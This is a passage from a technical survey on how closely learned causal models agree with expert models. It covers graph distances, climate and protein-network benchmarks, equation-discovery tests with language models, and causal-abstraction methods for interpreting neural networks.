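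None of these distances allows for hidden common causes. *Graph Distance Based on Cause-Effect Estimands with Latents* (Li and Kilbertus, 2025) introduces one that does, the fixing identification distance. Besides ordinary arrows, its graphs have double-headed arrows between variables that share an unobserved common cause. For each cause-effect pair, an algorithm lists every formula for the effect that it can derive from the learned graph, then does the same for the reference graph. The pair's score is the share of the learned graph's formulas that are missing from the reference graph's list. The score is 1 if the learned graph yields a formula for an effect that the reference graph leaves undetermined.

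In the hospital ward example, if the records omit severity, the correct graph has a double-headed arrow between treatment and inflammation, and no formula can recover the drug's effect from the records. If the learned graph lacks that arrow, it yields the simple comparison of treated with untreated patients, which made the drug look harmful, and that pair would score 1.

Li and Kilbertus tested the distance on 420 random graphs with five observed variables each. Reversing an arrow could change the distance greatly. Adding or removing a double-headed arrow changed it least on average, but occasionally had a large effect. In a separate comparison, the new distance had a correlation of 0.82 with Hamming distance, but it still varied considerably among graphs with the same Hamming distance. The main limitation is that the amount of computation grows faster than exponentially with the number of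 variables.

### Cases where a simple comparison fails

Whether an arrow is direct depends on which variables the graph includes. If a model includes treatment and damage but not inflammation, the physician should expect an arrow from treatment to damage. She can remove inflammation from her own graph before comparing it with the model's. The standard procedure, latent projection, draws an arrow between two remaining variables if a directed path connects them through removed variables only. It draws a double-headed arrow if they share a removed cause.

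Projection does not help if the model has an inflammation variable but estimates it poorly. Inflammation still varies when a noisy estimate of it is held fixed, so treatment and damage stay associated and a test may find a direct link that doesn't exist.

Feedback causes a different problem, because SID and the adjustment distances require graphs without cycles. A physician who believes that inflammation damages tissue and that damaged tissue causes more inflammation can unroll this loop in time. Inflammation on Monday affects damage on Tuesday, which affects inflammation on Wednesday, so the graph has no cycle. The measurements must be frequent enough to separate these steps.

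Time resolution can also make a link appear or disappear. If a drug acts within hours but the hospital records data once a day, the effect appears in the same day's record as the treatment. A method that only looks for links from one day to the next will miss it. Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data*, faced this problem with company accounts, where an action and its first effect on the balance sheet fall in the same quarter. They dated each balance at the start of the quarter instead of the end, which puts the effect one step after the action.

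The expert often has no firm view on some of the links, so a missing arrow could mean either "no effect" or "don't know". A distance that treats both as "no effect" will penalise the model for links the expert never ruled out. Jonnalagedda and colleagues asked annotators to label each of 781 possible links as direct, not direct or uncertain, and left the 130 uncertain ones out of the scores. The adjustment distances can also be computed for only chosen pairs of causes and effects. This only partly solves the problem, because checking a formula for one pair can require knowing about arrows elsewhere in the reference graph.

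An expert may also know how groups of variables are related but not how the individual variables are. She might know that drugs affect immune markers and that immune markers affect organs, but not how the markers affect one another. *Cluster-Dags as Powerful Background Knowledge For Causal Discovery* (2025) describes a version of the PC algorithm that accepts a graph of the relationships between groups as background knowledge.

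### Climate models and the observed atmosphere

A climate model is an expert model written as a computer program that combines the physics of fluids and energy with approximations for processes such as cloud formation. Researchers usually evaluate climate models by comparing statistics such as averages and variability with observations. But *Inferring causation from time series in Earth system sciences* warns that a model can match these statistics and still simulate the underlying processes badly. Nowack and colleagues therefore compared causal networks instead.

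They reduced daily maps of sea-level pressure to 50 regional patterns for each season, including several in the Pacific related to El Niño. Each pattern, averaged over three-day periods, became a variable. They derived the patterns from observation-based data and applied them to every climate model, so the variables were the same in every dataset. PCMCI then searched for links with delays of up to 30 days. Of the 24,500 possible links between different patterns, the main analysis used the 400 to 500 most significant in each network.

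The F1 score measured how closely a network matched a reference. It is 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of the network's links that the reference also contains, and recall R is the share of the reference's links that the network contains. A perfect match scores 1. A link counted as a match only if it had the same direction and sign as the reference link, and a delay within six days of the reference link's.

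The first test used only simulations. The researchers divided 210 years of simulated pre-industrial climate from each of 20 models into three periods. Networks from different periods of the same model were more alike than networks from different models. Models with shared code, including four based on the UK Met Office's HadGEM, also tended to have similar networks. Artificial data with random links scored very low against all the climate models. The networks therefore captured some features specific to each model and some common to all of them.

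The researchers then compared simulations of roughly 1948 to 2017 with a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a forecasting model. The models' scores formed a continuum from poor to good. Using a second reanalysis produced almost the same ranking of models.

Models with more realistic networks also had more realistic rainfall over land. The correlation was 0.7 worldwide and 0.5 in Africa and South Asia, but there was no significant relationship in Australia or Indonesia. The result held without five models that closely resembled others. Because the networks contained only pressure data, their correlation with rainfall is good evidence that they reflect processes that matter for the weather.

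The evidence about future rainfall is weaker. The network scores had a roughly parabolic relationship with projected changes in rainfall over land, which favoured an increase of 0.0 to 0.1 mm per day over the more extreme projections. But the curve is based on 20 models, some of them related, and Nowack and colleagues recommend checking it on other sets of models.

In this study the reference network is also an estimate. If an unmeasured driver produces the same false link in the reanalysis and in a climate model, the F1 score counts it as agreement. A high score shows that PCMCI finds similar links in both datasets, but not that every link is a real influence.

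Fu and colleagues applied CaDRe to temperatures from a climate simulation and compared its arrows with a reference from outside the algorithm, the direction of the wind, which carries heat from place to place. On their measure of how many wind-based links a method recovers, CaDRe scored 0.53 and the best of eight other methods scored 0.33. But wind is only a stand-in for the true graph. Heat also moves in other ways, so an arrow that runs against the wind is not necessarily a mistake.

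### A protein network with a consensus graph

The most widely used test of graph recovery on real data is a dataset that Karen Sachs and colleagues published in 2005. It contains measurements of 11 proteins and lipids in individual human immune cells, some taken after interventions on particular molecules. Biologists already agreed on how most of these molecules influence one another, and that consensus provides the expert graph. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) singles out this network among the standard benchmarks because the interventions let researchers check the direction of the arrows.

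*The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) reports results for 12 methods on 7,466 cells, using a version of the consensus graph with 17 arrows. The table shows some of these results. The highest possible SID is 110, one for each ordered pair of molecules.

| Method | Hamming distance | SID |
|---|---|---|
| Random graph | 33 | 56 |
| PC | 22 | 49 |
| NOTEARS | 17 | 48 |
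| GOLEM | 15 | 58 |
| GraN-DAG | 15 | 45 |
| DAGMA | 12 | 42 |

A graph with no arrows would have a Hamming distance of 17, and five of the 12 methods did no better. GOLEM's Hamming distance was less than half the random graph's, but its SID was slightly worse. Even DAGMA, the best method on both measures, would get 42 of the 110 possible effects wrong.

The results also depend on the data. *EML-CD* (2026) uses only the 853 cells measured without interventions, where PC has a Hamming distance of 11 instead of 22. Its precision of 0.429 and recall of 0.353 correspond to 14 arrows, of which 6 are correct. If each reversal counts as one error, the distance can be 11 only if the other 8 arrows all connect the right molecules but lack the right direction. *Scalable Bayesian structure learning of directed acyclic graphs via Laplace approximation* (2026) likewise notes that methods of this general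 type recover the links in this network far better than their directions.

The EML-CD method has almost the same Hamming distance as PC, 11.2 on average, but makes different mistakes. It finds about eight arrows and gets about six right. *Efficient Causal Structure Learning via Modular Subgraph Integration* (2026) reports an even sparser graph, with about five correct arrows and no false ones. That graph's Hamming distance is 12, the same as DAGMA's in the table, and its SID is still 45. A biologist choosing experiments might prefer a short list of reliable arrows to a longer one with many reversals, and Hamming distance alone would not help her choose.

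The reference graph is uncertain too. *Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Inferring Causal Structure* (2021) notes that it often varies by one or two arrows between studies, probably because the biologists' consensus contains a cycle. Some researchers delete an arrow to remove the cycle. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026), for example, deletes the one from the lipid PIP3 to the protein PLCγ. Others use a version with 20 arrows. An empty graph would be at a distance of about 20 from that version, and *Differentiable Cyclic Causal Discovery Under Unmeasured Confounders* (2025) reports distances of 21 for DAGMA and 18 for a method that allows both cycles and hidden common causes.

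Feedback probably explains some of the disagreement between data and consensus. According to *Cyclic Causal Discovery from Continuous Equilibrium Data* (2013), Sachs and colleagues failed to find three of the expected links and suspected that they were all part of feedback loops. The data contain strong signs of feedback. *MissNODAG* (2024) points out that a method that correctly finds a loop gets a worse score if the reference graph has none. *FASK with Interventional Knowledge Recovers Edges from the Sachs Model* (2018) also notes that some of the reference arrows represent influences that pass through unmeasured molecules. Given these uncertainties, a difference of one or two between methods' Hamming distances means little.

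### Benchmarks in 2026

One small network cannot show how well methods work in general. In *CausalArena*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested methods on structural causal models from a collection of 1,200, of which 1,000 are synthetic, 100 describe realistic operations and 100 use scientific formulas. They also used real datasets with published graphs. No method was best in every case, and methods that did well on the synthetic models did not reliably do well on the others.

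This matters especially for the newest methods, which learn to infer graphs by training on many artificial examples. *FoundCause* (2026) describes one such method and tests it on 14 benchmarks, including the protein data. A high score may partly reflect a benchmark's similarity to the training examples. *CausalArena* therefore keeps half of its models private for later tests.

Jonnalagedda and colleagues built a harder test from the accounts of 2,901 US companies over 31 quarters. Their expert graph covers the effects of 71 types of corporate action on 11 financial quantities. Excluding uncertain cases, it has 222 direct links and 429 pairs with no direct link. Each method ranked the possible links, and its score was the chance that it ranked a direct link above a pair without one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

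When the researchers compared links from the same action, the causal discovery methods scored between 0.53 and 0.70, and correlation between each action and later changes scored 0.82. But a rule that used none of the companies' data, only how often experts linked each quantity to other actions, scored 0.86. Much of the apparent success could therefore come from knowing which quantities respond to many actions. When the researchers compared links to the same quantity, which removes this advantage, correlation scored 0.64 and the best discovery method scored 0.58.

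Part of the difficulty is a lack of data, since 132 of the 222 direct links involve actions too rare for a reliable test of a small effect. The researchers also tried giving the method more of the expert's knowledge. For quantities such as income and cash flow, they adjusted for the other direct causes in the expert graph, which should separate direct links from indirect ones. The score fell from 0.65 to 0.53, close to what guessing would give.

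The same tests could fail in the same way on a learned model's latent variables, so a mismatch with the expert's graph may come from the test rather than the model. However, a researcher can run a learned model as often as she likes and change one variable at a time to see which others change, so she does not have to rely on passive data.

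## Agreement about the form and size of an influence

Suppose the physician and a trained model agree that treatment affects inflammation and inflammation affects damage. With T = 1 for treated patients and T = 0 for the rest, the physician's equations are

inflammation := 10 − 3T + N2

damage := inflammation + N3

and the learned model's are

inflammation := 7 + 3T + N2

damage := 17 − inflammation + N3

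The two models differ in the sign of both effects, but their structural Hamming distance and SID are both 0 because their graphs are the same. They also forecast the same average damage, 7 for treated patients and 10 for untreated ones.

Peyrard and West (2020), in *A Ladder of Causal Distances*, give an example with two variables. Let A be the daily intake of a drug and B the gain in life expectancy. One model has B := A + N and the other has B := −A + N, where N is noise. The two models have the same graph, but the first implies that people should take the drug and the second that they should avoid it. If intake varies little compared with the noise, the two models also predict almost the same data.

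### From the same sign to the same counterfactual

An expert can require more or less agreement about an influence. In the physician's differential equation for inflammation, dI/dt = p − cI − kTI, T is the drug's concentration. Inflammation stops changing when it reaches p/(c + kT). With p = 10, c = 1 and k = 0.5, this level is 10/(1 + 0.5T), which falls from 10 without the drug to 5 at a concentration of 2 and 2 at a concentration of 8. Suppose patients' levels are normally distributed around these averages with variance 1. Each rival mechanism in the table meets one of the expert's requirements but fails the next.

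| What the rival shares with the physician's mechanism | Rival mechanism | What it does not share |
|---|---|---|
| Sign: less inflammation at a concentration of 8 than at 0 | Average of 10 − 3T + 0.3T² | Monotone shape: inflammation falls to 2.5 at a concentration of 5, then rises to 5.2 at 8 |
| Monotone shape: inflammation falls over the whole range | Average of 10 − T | Functional family: a straight line, which gives 8 instead of 5 at a concentration of 2 |
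| Functional family | Average of 10/(1 + 0.25T) | Coefficients: k is half as large, so the average is 6.7 instead of 5 at a concentration of 2 |
| Coefficients | Same averages, noise variance of 4 | Interventional distribution: setting the concentration to 2 leaves 16% of patients above 7, instead of 2% |
| Interventional distribution | Same averages and variance, but each patient's noise changes sign above a concentration of 5 | Counterfactuals: a patient with inflammation of 6 at a concentration of 2 would have had 1 at a concentration of 8, instead of 3 |

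"Family" and "coefficients" here describe the average response, so a mechanism that meets one demand also meets all the earlier ones. A trial can easily miss a difference. For example, the straight line matches the physician's curve at concentrations of 0 and 8, so a trial comparing only those two would show no disagreement.

No experiment can settle the last row. De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, explains why with an imaginary patient, Alice, who took a dose of 4 and had a health score of 5, about 2.8 below the average for that dose. At a dose of 6, she would have been equally far below average in one model, with a score of 6.9, and equally far above average in another, with a score of 12.6. Both models predict the same results for every randomised trial, and nobody can observe Alice at both doses with everything else unchanged.

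De Lara also points out that a model that only adds noise to an average always gives the first answer. The earlier calculation that a treated patient with inflammation of 8 would have had 11 without the drug relied on such a model.

The choice can matter greatly to patients. *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (2022) describes a family of models for yes-or-no variables that make the same predictions for every intervention but different ones for counterfactuals. For example, if half the patients recover with a drug and half recover without it, the drug may do nothing, or it may cure half the patients and harm the other half. A physician may have good reasons to prefer one account, but a trial of the drug cannot rule out a model based on the other.

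### Why formulas are hard to compare

Suppose the amount x of a drug in the blood decays according to

dx/dt = −kx

A model that stores z = log x instead obeys

dz/dt = (1/x)(dx/dt) = −k

The two equations describe the same mechanism in different coordinates. The rate of change is proportional to the amount in the first and constant in the second, so someone comparing the formulas term by term would wrongly conclude that they disagree. Both give a half-life of (ln 2)/k, and halving x is the same intervention as lowering z by ln 2.

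A learned equation can look different from an expert's and still describe the same dynamics. *Discovering interpretable low-dimensional dynamics using maximum entropy* (Chung, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) presents Edwin, a method that compresses data into a few latent variables and finds equations for them. For a cloud of randomly moving particles, Edwin found one variable, Z, with dZ/dt proportional to −Z². Physicists would more often say that the variance of the particles' positions grows at a constant rate. The two descriptions agree because Z is proportional to 1 divided by the variance. Chung and colleagues could tell this because Edwin also learns how Z relates to the particles' positions.

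Edwin was compared with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses and reconstructs data. The autoencoder also learned equations for its latent variables, but the scale and sign of those variables were arbitrary, and the equations differed substantially from one training run to the next. The formulas alone would not show whether two runs had found different mechanisms or the same mechanism in different coordinates.

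A researcher therefore has to fix the coordinates, including the units and the scale of each latent variable, before comparing formulas. The unit of time matters because a decay rate of 0.5 per hour is the same as 12 per day. Rescaling a latent variable can also change a coefficient. If dx/dt = −bx², then w = 10x obeys dw/dt = −(b/10)w².

The researcher also has to settle the alignment map, including its direction. In the example at the start of this section, suppose the learned model's "inflammation" is 17 minus the physician's. Substituting this into the learned model's equations gives the physician's equations, apart from a harmless change in the sign of one noise term, so the two models agree. If the variable instead rises with a patient's measured inflammation, the disagreement is real. The researcher should use separate evidence about the variable to decide between these cases, because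 choosing the map that makes the equations match would assume that the models agree.

Formulas can be hard to compare even in the same coordinates. *ERBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that search for equations, uses software to check whether the difference or ratio of two formulas simplifies to a constant. This check can miss equivalent formulas, while comparing numerical values can accept formulas that aren't equivalent. On a set of formulas from physics, both checks were right every time, so the problem may be small for short, familiar equations. But the ratio rule matches y = x with y = 2x, so it tests the form of an influence and not its size.

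Other studies judge agreement by different rules. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) treats integer exponents as part of a formula's structure but an exponent of 1/3 as a constant to fit, and it ignores extra terms that barely change the output. *Know When the Equation Is Wrong* (2026) reports two scores, one for matching the reference formula and one for matching its predictions, including some outside the training range. *Complex Equation Learner* (2026) relies on predictions outside the training range, because a flexible curve can fit the data without having the right form.

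### Measuring differences in behaviour

Researchers can compare mechanisms by the distance between the probability distributions they produce, regardless of how the mechanisms are written. One common choice is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. At a concentration of 2, the distance from the physician's mechanism is 1.7 for the rival with half her k and 0.8 for the rival with the larger noise. The straight line is at a distance of 3 there but 0 at concentrations of 0 and 8, so the result depends on which concentrations the researcher chooses.

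For a cause X and an effect Y, with D as the chosen distance, two comparisons are possible:

conditional distance at x = D(p₁(y | x), p₂(y | x))

interventional distance at x = D(p₁(y | do(x)), p₂(y | do(x)))

In the hospital ward example, the network's forecasts of 7 for treated patients and 4 for untreated ones match the averages in the records exactly. But each is wrong by 3 points as a prediction of what would happen if the hospital treated everyone or no one.

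Peyrard and West average the interventional distance over all variables and many values of each. The two life-expectancy models have identical graphs, but the distance between them is about 0.63 when intake and noise vary equally. When intake varies only a tenth as much as the noise, the distance is still 0.34, even though their data look almost the same. Peyrard and West also define a similar distance for counterfactuals.

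Le Goff and Devijver (2025), in *SCMD*, add up interventional distances over every pair of variables. They measure distance with a kernel, a function that scores how close two outcomes are. If one model has Y := aX + N, the other has Y := bX + N, and N has variance 1, then setting X to x gives a distance of

√{2√(s/(s + 2)) × [1 − exp(−(a − b)²x² / (2(s + 2)))]}

where s is the squared width of the kernel. With s = 1, a = 1 and x = 1, the distance is 0.04 for b = 0.9 and 0.75 for b = −1, so a wrong sign counts for much more than a small error in size.

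The total distance defined by Le Goff and Devijver can be zero for models that differ, although they state that it is zero only for identical models. Their formula gives zero at x = 0 whatever the coefficients are. Averaging over many values of x, which they also propose, removes that problem. The averaged distance would still be zero for De Lara's two models of Alice, which differ only in their counterfactuals.

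The choice of measure can change which method looks best. Dhanakshirur and colleagues tested two standard methods, PC and GES, on simulated data with 20 variables. GES scored better on Hamming distance and SID, but PC scored better on the team's continuous version of SID, which takes the size of effects into account (83 against 134, where lower is better). Garant (2016), in *Evaluating Causal Models by Comparing Interventional Distributions*, likewise found that graph measures often correspond poorly to the accuracy of predicted interventions. *The Case for Evaluating Causal Models Using Interventional Measures and Empirical Data* (2019) reports a survey of 91 papers, 21 of which used neither kind of measure and checked only how well a method had learned statistical associations.

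If nobody knows the true mechanism, researchers can still hold back some interventions during training and test the model on them. *PACER* (2026) does this for a dataset of disrupted genes that has no reference graph. Its score is the average of −log p(y | do(x)) over the held-out outcomes, so a model does badly if it gives low probability to what happened. This compares the model with measurements from the cells rather than with a biologist's account of them, but researchers can score the biologist's account the same way if it also gives probabilities.

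### A test on 80 simulated systems

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *UNSATZ*, tested whether language models can find the form of a mechanism by running experiments. They generated 80 systems in 20 domains, including chemical reactions, ecosystems and networks. Each system is a short program whose equations the language model has no access to. The model is told which signals it can measure and which settings it can change, but not how many hidden quantities affect them. Some signals may be irrelevant.

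Every experiment uses part of a fixed budget. In one ecosystem with a budget of 243 units, an ordinary run uses 2 units, holding a population at a fixed value uses 8, and reading a hidden quantity at a single moment uses 15. The language model writes its hypothesis as a program in the same language as the true one, and a shared fitting procedure estimates the coefficients. Ji and colleagues included a system only if its true program passed the final tests after being fitted to experiments within the budget, with the fit starting from the right coefficients.

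The tests cover starting values or settings outside the usual range, interventions (including some that were unavailable to the language model), and runs up to ten times longer than normal. For the 64 systems without built-in randomness, the prediction error in the worst group of tests must be less than a tenth of the system's variation. Ji and colleagues score the other 16 on predicted distributions or probabilities. The formula itself doesn't affect the score.

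OpenAI's GPT 6 Astra solved 48 systems (60%) and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38. The other seven language models solved between 17 (21%) and 24. Older equation-finding methods and neural networks together solved 14 of the 64 non-random systems, while GPT 6 Astra solved 39 of them.

In most of the failed attempts, the language models had enough data but proposed the wrong form. In 268 of 490 failed attempts, the true program passed after the standard procedure fitted its coefficients to data from the experiments the language model had run. It passed in another 180 when the fit started from the true coefficients.

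Knowing the right variables helped only a little. Ji and colleagues gave four of the language models direct measurements of every hidden quantity in 18 systems. The models succeeded in 17 of 72 attempts, compared with 8 when the quantities were hidden. On comparable systems that had no hidden quantities, the same four models succeeded in 45 of 60 attempts. The 18 systems were therefore hard mainly for reasons other than their hidden quantities.

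The right graph was not enough either. In a network of twelve nodes, GPT and DeepSeek v4.1 Flash both found all 16 arrows. Their equations for the fourth node were

DeepSeek: dx₄/dt = −ax₄ + wu(x₅ + x₈ − 2x₄) + c

GPT: dx₄/dt = ax₄ − bx₄³ + gu[tanh(x₅ − x₄) + k tanh(x₈ − x₄)] + h

where u is an external setting and the other letters are fitted coefficients. In DeepSeek's equation, a neighbour's influence grows in proportion to its difference from the node. The function tanh is almost the same as a straight line for small differences but levels off at 1, so a difference of 3 has an effect of 3 in one equation and about 1 in the other. DeepSeek's test error was 0.97 and GPT's was 0.094, just under the limit.

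Across all the systems, 47% of final programs with the true graph passed, compared with 17% of those without it. A correct graph is therefore useful evidence that a program will pass, but slightly more than half the programs with one failed.

A close fit to the purchased data could also mislead. In one ecosystem, DeepSeek revised its program and reduced the training error by 76%, but the test error rose from 0.29 to 126. At the lowest feed rate, the revised equation for one population b was

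db/dt = −0.427b + 0.441b²

The population shrinks if it is below about 0.97 and grows without limit if it is above. It never reached this threshold in the runs DeepSeek had obtained at that feed rate. In a hidden test at another feed rate, the threshold was 1.8 and the population started at 7.3.

### Agreement with the expert or only with the system

Ji and colleagues also compared the 230 programs that passed with the true ones.

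| Compared with the true program | Passing programs |
|---|---|
| Same terms | 6 |
| Same graph and the same types of term | 18 |
| Same graph but a different type of term | 153 |
| Extra or missing links | 28 |
| Different number of hidden quantities | 25 |

So 224 of the 230 differ from the true program in their terms. Do they agree with an expert who believes the true equations?

There is a good case that most of them do. If an expert's equations are meant to predict what would happen under various conditions, a program that gives nearly the same predictions under new interventions, in new ranges and over long runs supports the same practical decisions. The decay example shows that two models can have different terms but the same mechanism. A little evidence also suggests that passing programs help with new problems. After solving one system, a language model that started from its own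 program solved a related system with a shared mechanism in 5 of 6 cases, compared with 2 of 6 without the program.

But many of the differences go beyond notation. For example, 105 of the passing programs lack a function that the true program uses, such as an exponential or a sine, and contain no other function that could express it exactly. Their approximations pass these tests but may fail others. Some differences would also matter to an expert. In one ecosystem, each population feeds on a resource that the other depletes, but GPT passed with a program in which both populations deplete both resources. An ecologist who used this program to learn which species threatens which food supply would get the wrong answer.

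Passing these tests therefore shows that the model agrees with the system, within their tolerance and range. It shows that the model agrees with the expert only on claims the tests could have contradicted. The ecologist could test her claim directly by removing one population and measuring both resources. If her equations are wrong, a model that passes every test on the real system will disagree with them.

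*DiscoverPhysics* (2026) scores the two kinds of agreement separately. Language models investigate simulated worlds with unfamiliar physical laws, then submit a law and a written explanation. A submission passes only if its law predicts the paths of new particles and its explanation closely matches a guide written by people.

Shetty and Braga-Neto (2026) found in *LLM-IDEA* that in two of the 11 public worlds, the guide gives credit for a distinction that no permitted experiment can reveal. All 15 submissions with accurate paths in those worlds failed on the explanation, compared with 5 of 9 in worlds without this problem. The 15 submissions' explanations differed from those of the people who wrote the guide even though their paths matched the system, and more permitted experiments could not have helped.

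Shetty and Braga-Neto detect such cases by calculating how a slight change in each parameter affects each prediction. If some combination of changes leaves every prediction the same, the experiment cannot determine those parameters separately. They then check whether this is true of every experiment the researcher is allowed to run. In another collection of equations, 60 of 62 systems passed the basic check with their original data. One exception was a capacitor charging through a resistor. Its charge Q follows dQ/dt = V/R − Q/(RC), so measurements of Q can determine V/R and RC but not the voltage V, resistance R and capacitance C separately. An engineer comparing a learned model with her own should therefore compare V/R and RC, because the two models can have different values of R and still predict the same charge.

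## Agreement inside the network: causal abstraction and its limits

Most large neural networks have no named variables to compare with an expert's. Each layer turns one long list of numbers, called activations, into the next. The physician can use causal abstraction to look for inflammation in these activations. She tests whether changing some part of them has the same effects as changing inflammation in her model.

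Researchers mostly study causal abstraction in language models, on tasks simple enough for the expert model to be a short algorithm. One such task is adding two-digit numbers. The method taught in schools has three rules:

carry := 1 if the ones digits add up to 10 or more, otherwise 0

tens := sum of the tens digits + carry

ones := last digit of the sum of the ones digits

For 27 + 64, the ones digits add to 11, so the carry is 1, the tens come to 2 + 6 + 1 = 9, and the answer is 91. A language model that outputs 91 may use this algorithm, or it may have reached 91 some other way.

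### Intervening before or after translating

Geiger and colleagues call the expert model an abstraction of the network if intervening on the activations and translating them with the alignment map can happen in either order. For every input and every intervention,

translation of (network after the intervention) = expert model after (translation of the intervention)

On the left, a researcher changes some activations, runs the rest of the network and translates the result into the expert model's variables. On the right, she translates the input and the change first, then computes the result in the expert model.

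Nobody can try every possible change to the activations of a large network. Researchers therefore use interchange interventions, which insert only activations that the network itself produces on some other input. The expert model then determines what the inserted activations should mean. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, give an example with the sums 27 + 64 and 18 + 11:

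1. Run the network on 18 + 11, the source, and save its activations at one layer.
2. Run the network on 27 + 64, the base, up to the same layer.
3. Replace the part of the activations that the alignment map assigns to the carry with its value from the source.
4. Let the network finish and read its output.

In the expert model, 18 + 11 has a carry of 0, because 8 + 1 = 9. With that carry, 27 + 64 comes to 81, so the network passes if it outputs 81. An output of 91 would suggest that the replaced part doesn't affect the answer, and an output of 29 would suggest that it contains the whole answer to 18 + 11, not just the carry. Since 81 is wrong for both sums, a network can't pass this test just by adding correctly.

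Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network's output matches the expert model's. A score of 100% means the outputs matched on every pair of inputs tested.

### Finding the alignment map

A concept rarely corresponds to a separate group of neurons. The small network for "A and B" described earlier failed its test when the researchers swapped a single hidden unit, but passed when they first rotated the hidden values. Its two hidden values are −0.34 and 0.94 when A is false and B is true, and 0.60 and 1.28 when both are true. Rotating them gives the truth values of A and B, which are 0 and 1 in the first case and 1 and 1 in the second. Copying the first rotated value from the second case into the first, then rotating back, gives 0.60 and 1.28. The output becomes 0.08, which counts as true, the correct result when A and B are both true.

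Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search to learn the right rotation, which nobody can guess for a network with hundreds of activations per layer. The researcher chooses a layer and the number of rotated values to assign to each of the expert's variables. Starting from a random rotation, the method performs many swaps, compares each output with the expert model's, and adjusts the rotation to reduce the mismatch. The network and the expert model stay fixed.

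Geiger and colleagues first tried this on a small network that receives four objects and decides whether the first two match if and only if the last two do. The natural algorithm checks each pair, then compares the two results. In the network's first layer, the best rotation for these two variables reached 100% accuracy, while the best assignment of the variables to groups of neurons reached 73%. In the third layer, the learned rotations scored about 50%, the same as guessing.

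Their second test used BERT, a language model they had trained to predict whether one sentence implies another. The sentences differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car", and the proposed variable is whether the first word implies the second. This variable also reached 100%, but when the researchers searched the part of the activations assigned to it, they could split that part almost perfectly into one part for each word. The swap may therefore have copied the two words, with later layers computing how they are related. In the network that compares objects, the same search did not find the identity of the first object, so that network had already computed whether the pair matched.

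A swap of "inflammation" might succeed because it copies the blood tests from which a later layer computes inflammation. The physician's variable would then appear to exist at a point where the network has not yet applied her mechanism.

### Tests of proposed algorithms in language models

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested several proposed algorithms in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods of interpreting a network's internals. For multiple-choice questions, the expert model finds the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter printed there. Suppose the right answer is the fourth of A, B, C and D in the base question and the second of W, X, Y and Z in the source question. Swapping in the source question's position should make the network output B, while swapping in its letter should make the network output X.

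The table shows how often swaps found by distributed alignment search gave the expected output in two language models, Google's Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion). The first number is the average over layers, and the number in brackets is for the best layer.

| Variable in the expert model | Gemma 2 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer, simple questions about colours | 77% (93%) | 77% (91%) |
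| Position of the right answer, school science questions | 76% (88%) | 74% (84%) |
| Continent of a city | 75% (85%) | 75% (83%) |
| Country of a city | 57% (67%) | 58% (64%) |
| Carry in two-digit addition | 31% (35%) | 54% (65%) |

The results support the proposed algorithm for multiple-choice questions fairly well, but not the one for addition. In half the addition tests, the base and source are random sums, and about half of these pairs have the same carry, so a swap with no effect would succeed about 25% of the time. Mueller and colleagues describe the carry results as at chance for Gemma and only faintly positive for Llama, although Llama adds correctly 96% of the time. They suggest that the networks may have no carry variable, or may represent it in a way that no rotation can isolate.

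An accuracy of 65% could mean that the algorithm is nearly right everywhere, exactly right for some sums and wrong for the rest, or right only by coincidence. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) explored the second possibility in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from OpenAI, to add three numbers between 1 and 10. The network might add the first two numbers and then the third, or start with another pair.

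In the first four layers, swaps could replace each of the three numbers separately, so the network had not yet added any of them. By layer 11 it had added all three. Between these layers, no proposed intermediate step was fully accurate, though adding the first two numbers before the third matched best. This order is natural for GPT-2, which processes text from left to right and cannot use the third number while processing the second.

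Pîslar and colleagues then let the expert model use different algorithms for different inputs. They tested swaps between every pair of inputs and assigned each algorithm as many inputs as possible while keeping its accuracy above a chosen threshold. The remaining inputs went to a trivial model that computes the whole answer in one step. This model always passes the swap test but explains nothing, so the share of inputs assigned to the other algorithms measures how much the combined model explains.

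They also trained GPT-2 on logic problems with 64 possible inputs. When they required perfect accuracy, no single algorithm covered more than about half the inputs, but one combination of algorithms covered 75% and another 88%. These figures are somewhat generous because the researchers selected the inputs for each algorithm based on whether swaps between them succeeded, which partly explains the high accuracy on those inputs.

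Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, add a check for this. They also look for groups of inputs within which swaps nearly always succeed, but then train a classifier to predict which group an unseen input belongs to. If the classifier succeeds, the groups reflect a real difference between inputs, and that difference can show what the expert model lacks.

Their main example is a version of GPT-2 trained to compute "(P and Q) or R". They proposed that a place in the seventh layer already contained the final answer, and 78% of swaps agreed with this proposal. In the group where swaps succeeded, "P and Q" was almost always false, so the final answer was just R. The place therefore seems to contain R rather than the final answer. If P, Q and R are independent and each is true half the time, a place containing only R would pass 81% of swaps, close to the observed 78%.

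A swap can fail if "P and Q" is true in the base and everything is false in the source. Replacing the answer should make the output false, but replacing only R leaves it true. Li and colleagues then added "P and Q" to the expert model as a separate variable and repeated the procedure, which eventually recovered the full structure. The 78% was a precise result about a different variable, which a single overall score could not have shown.

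### Flexible maps can match any algorithm

These studies restrict the alignment map to rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. The restriction comes from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network stores each concept along particular directions in its activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without the restriction. They proved that if the map can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

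- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to arrange the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

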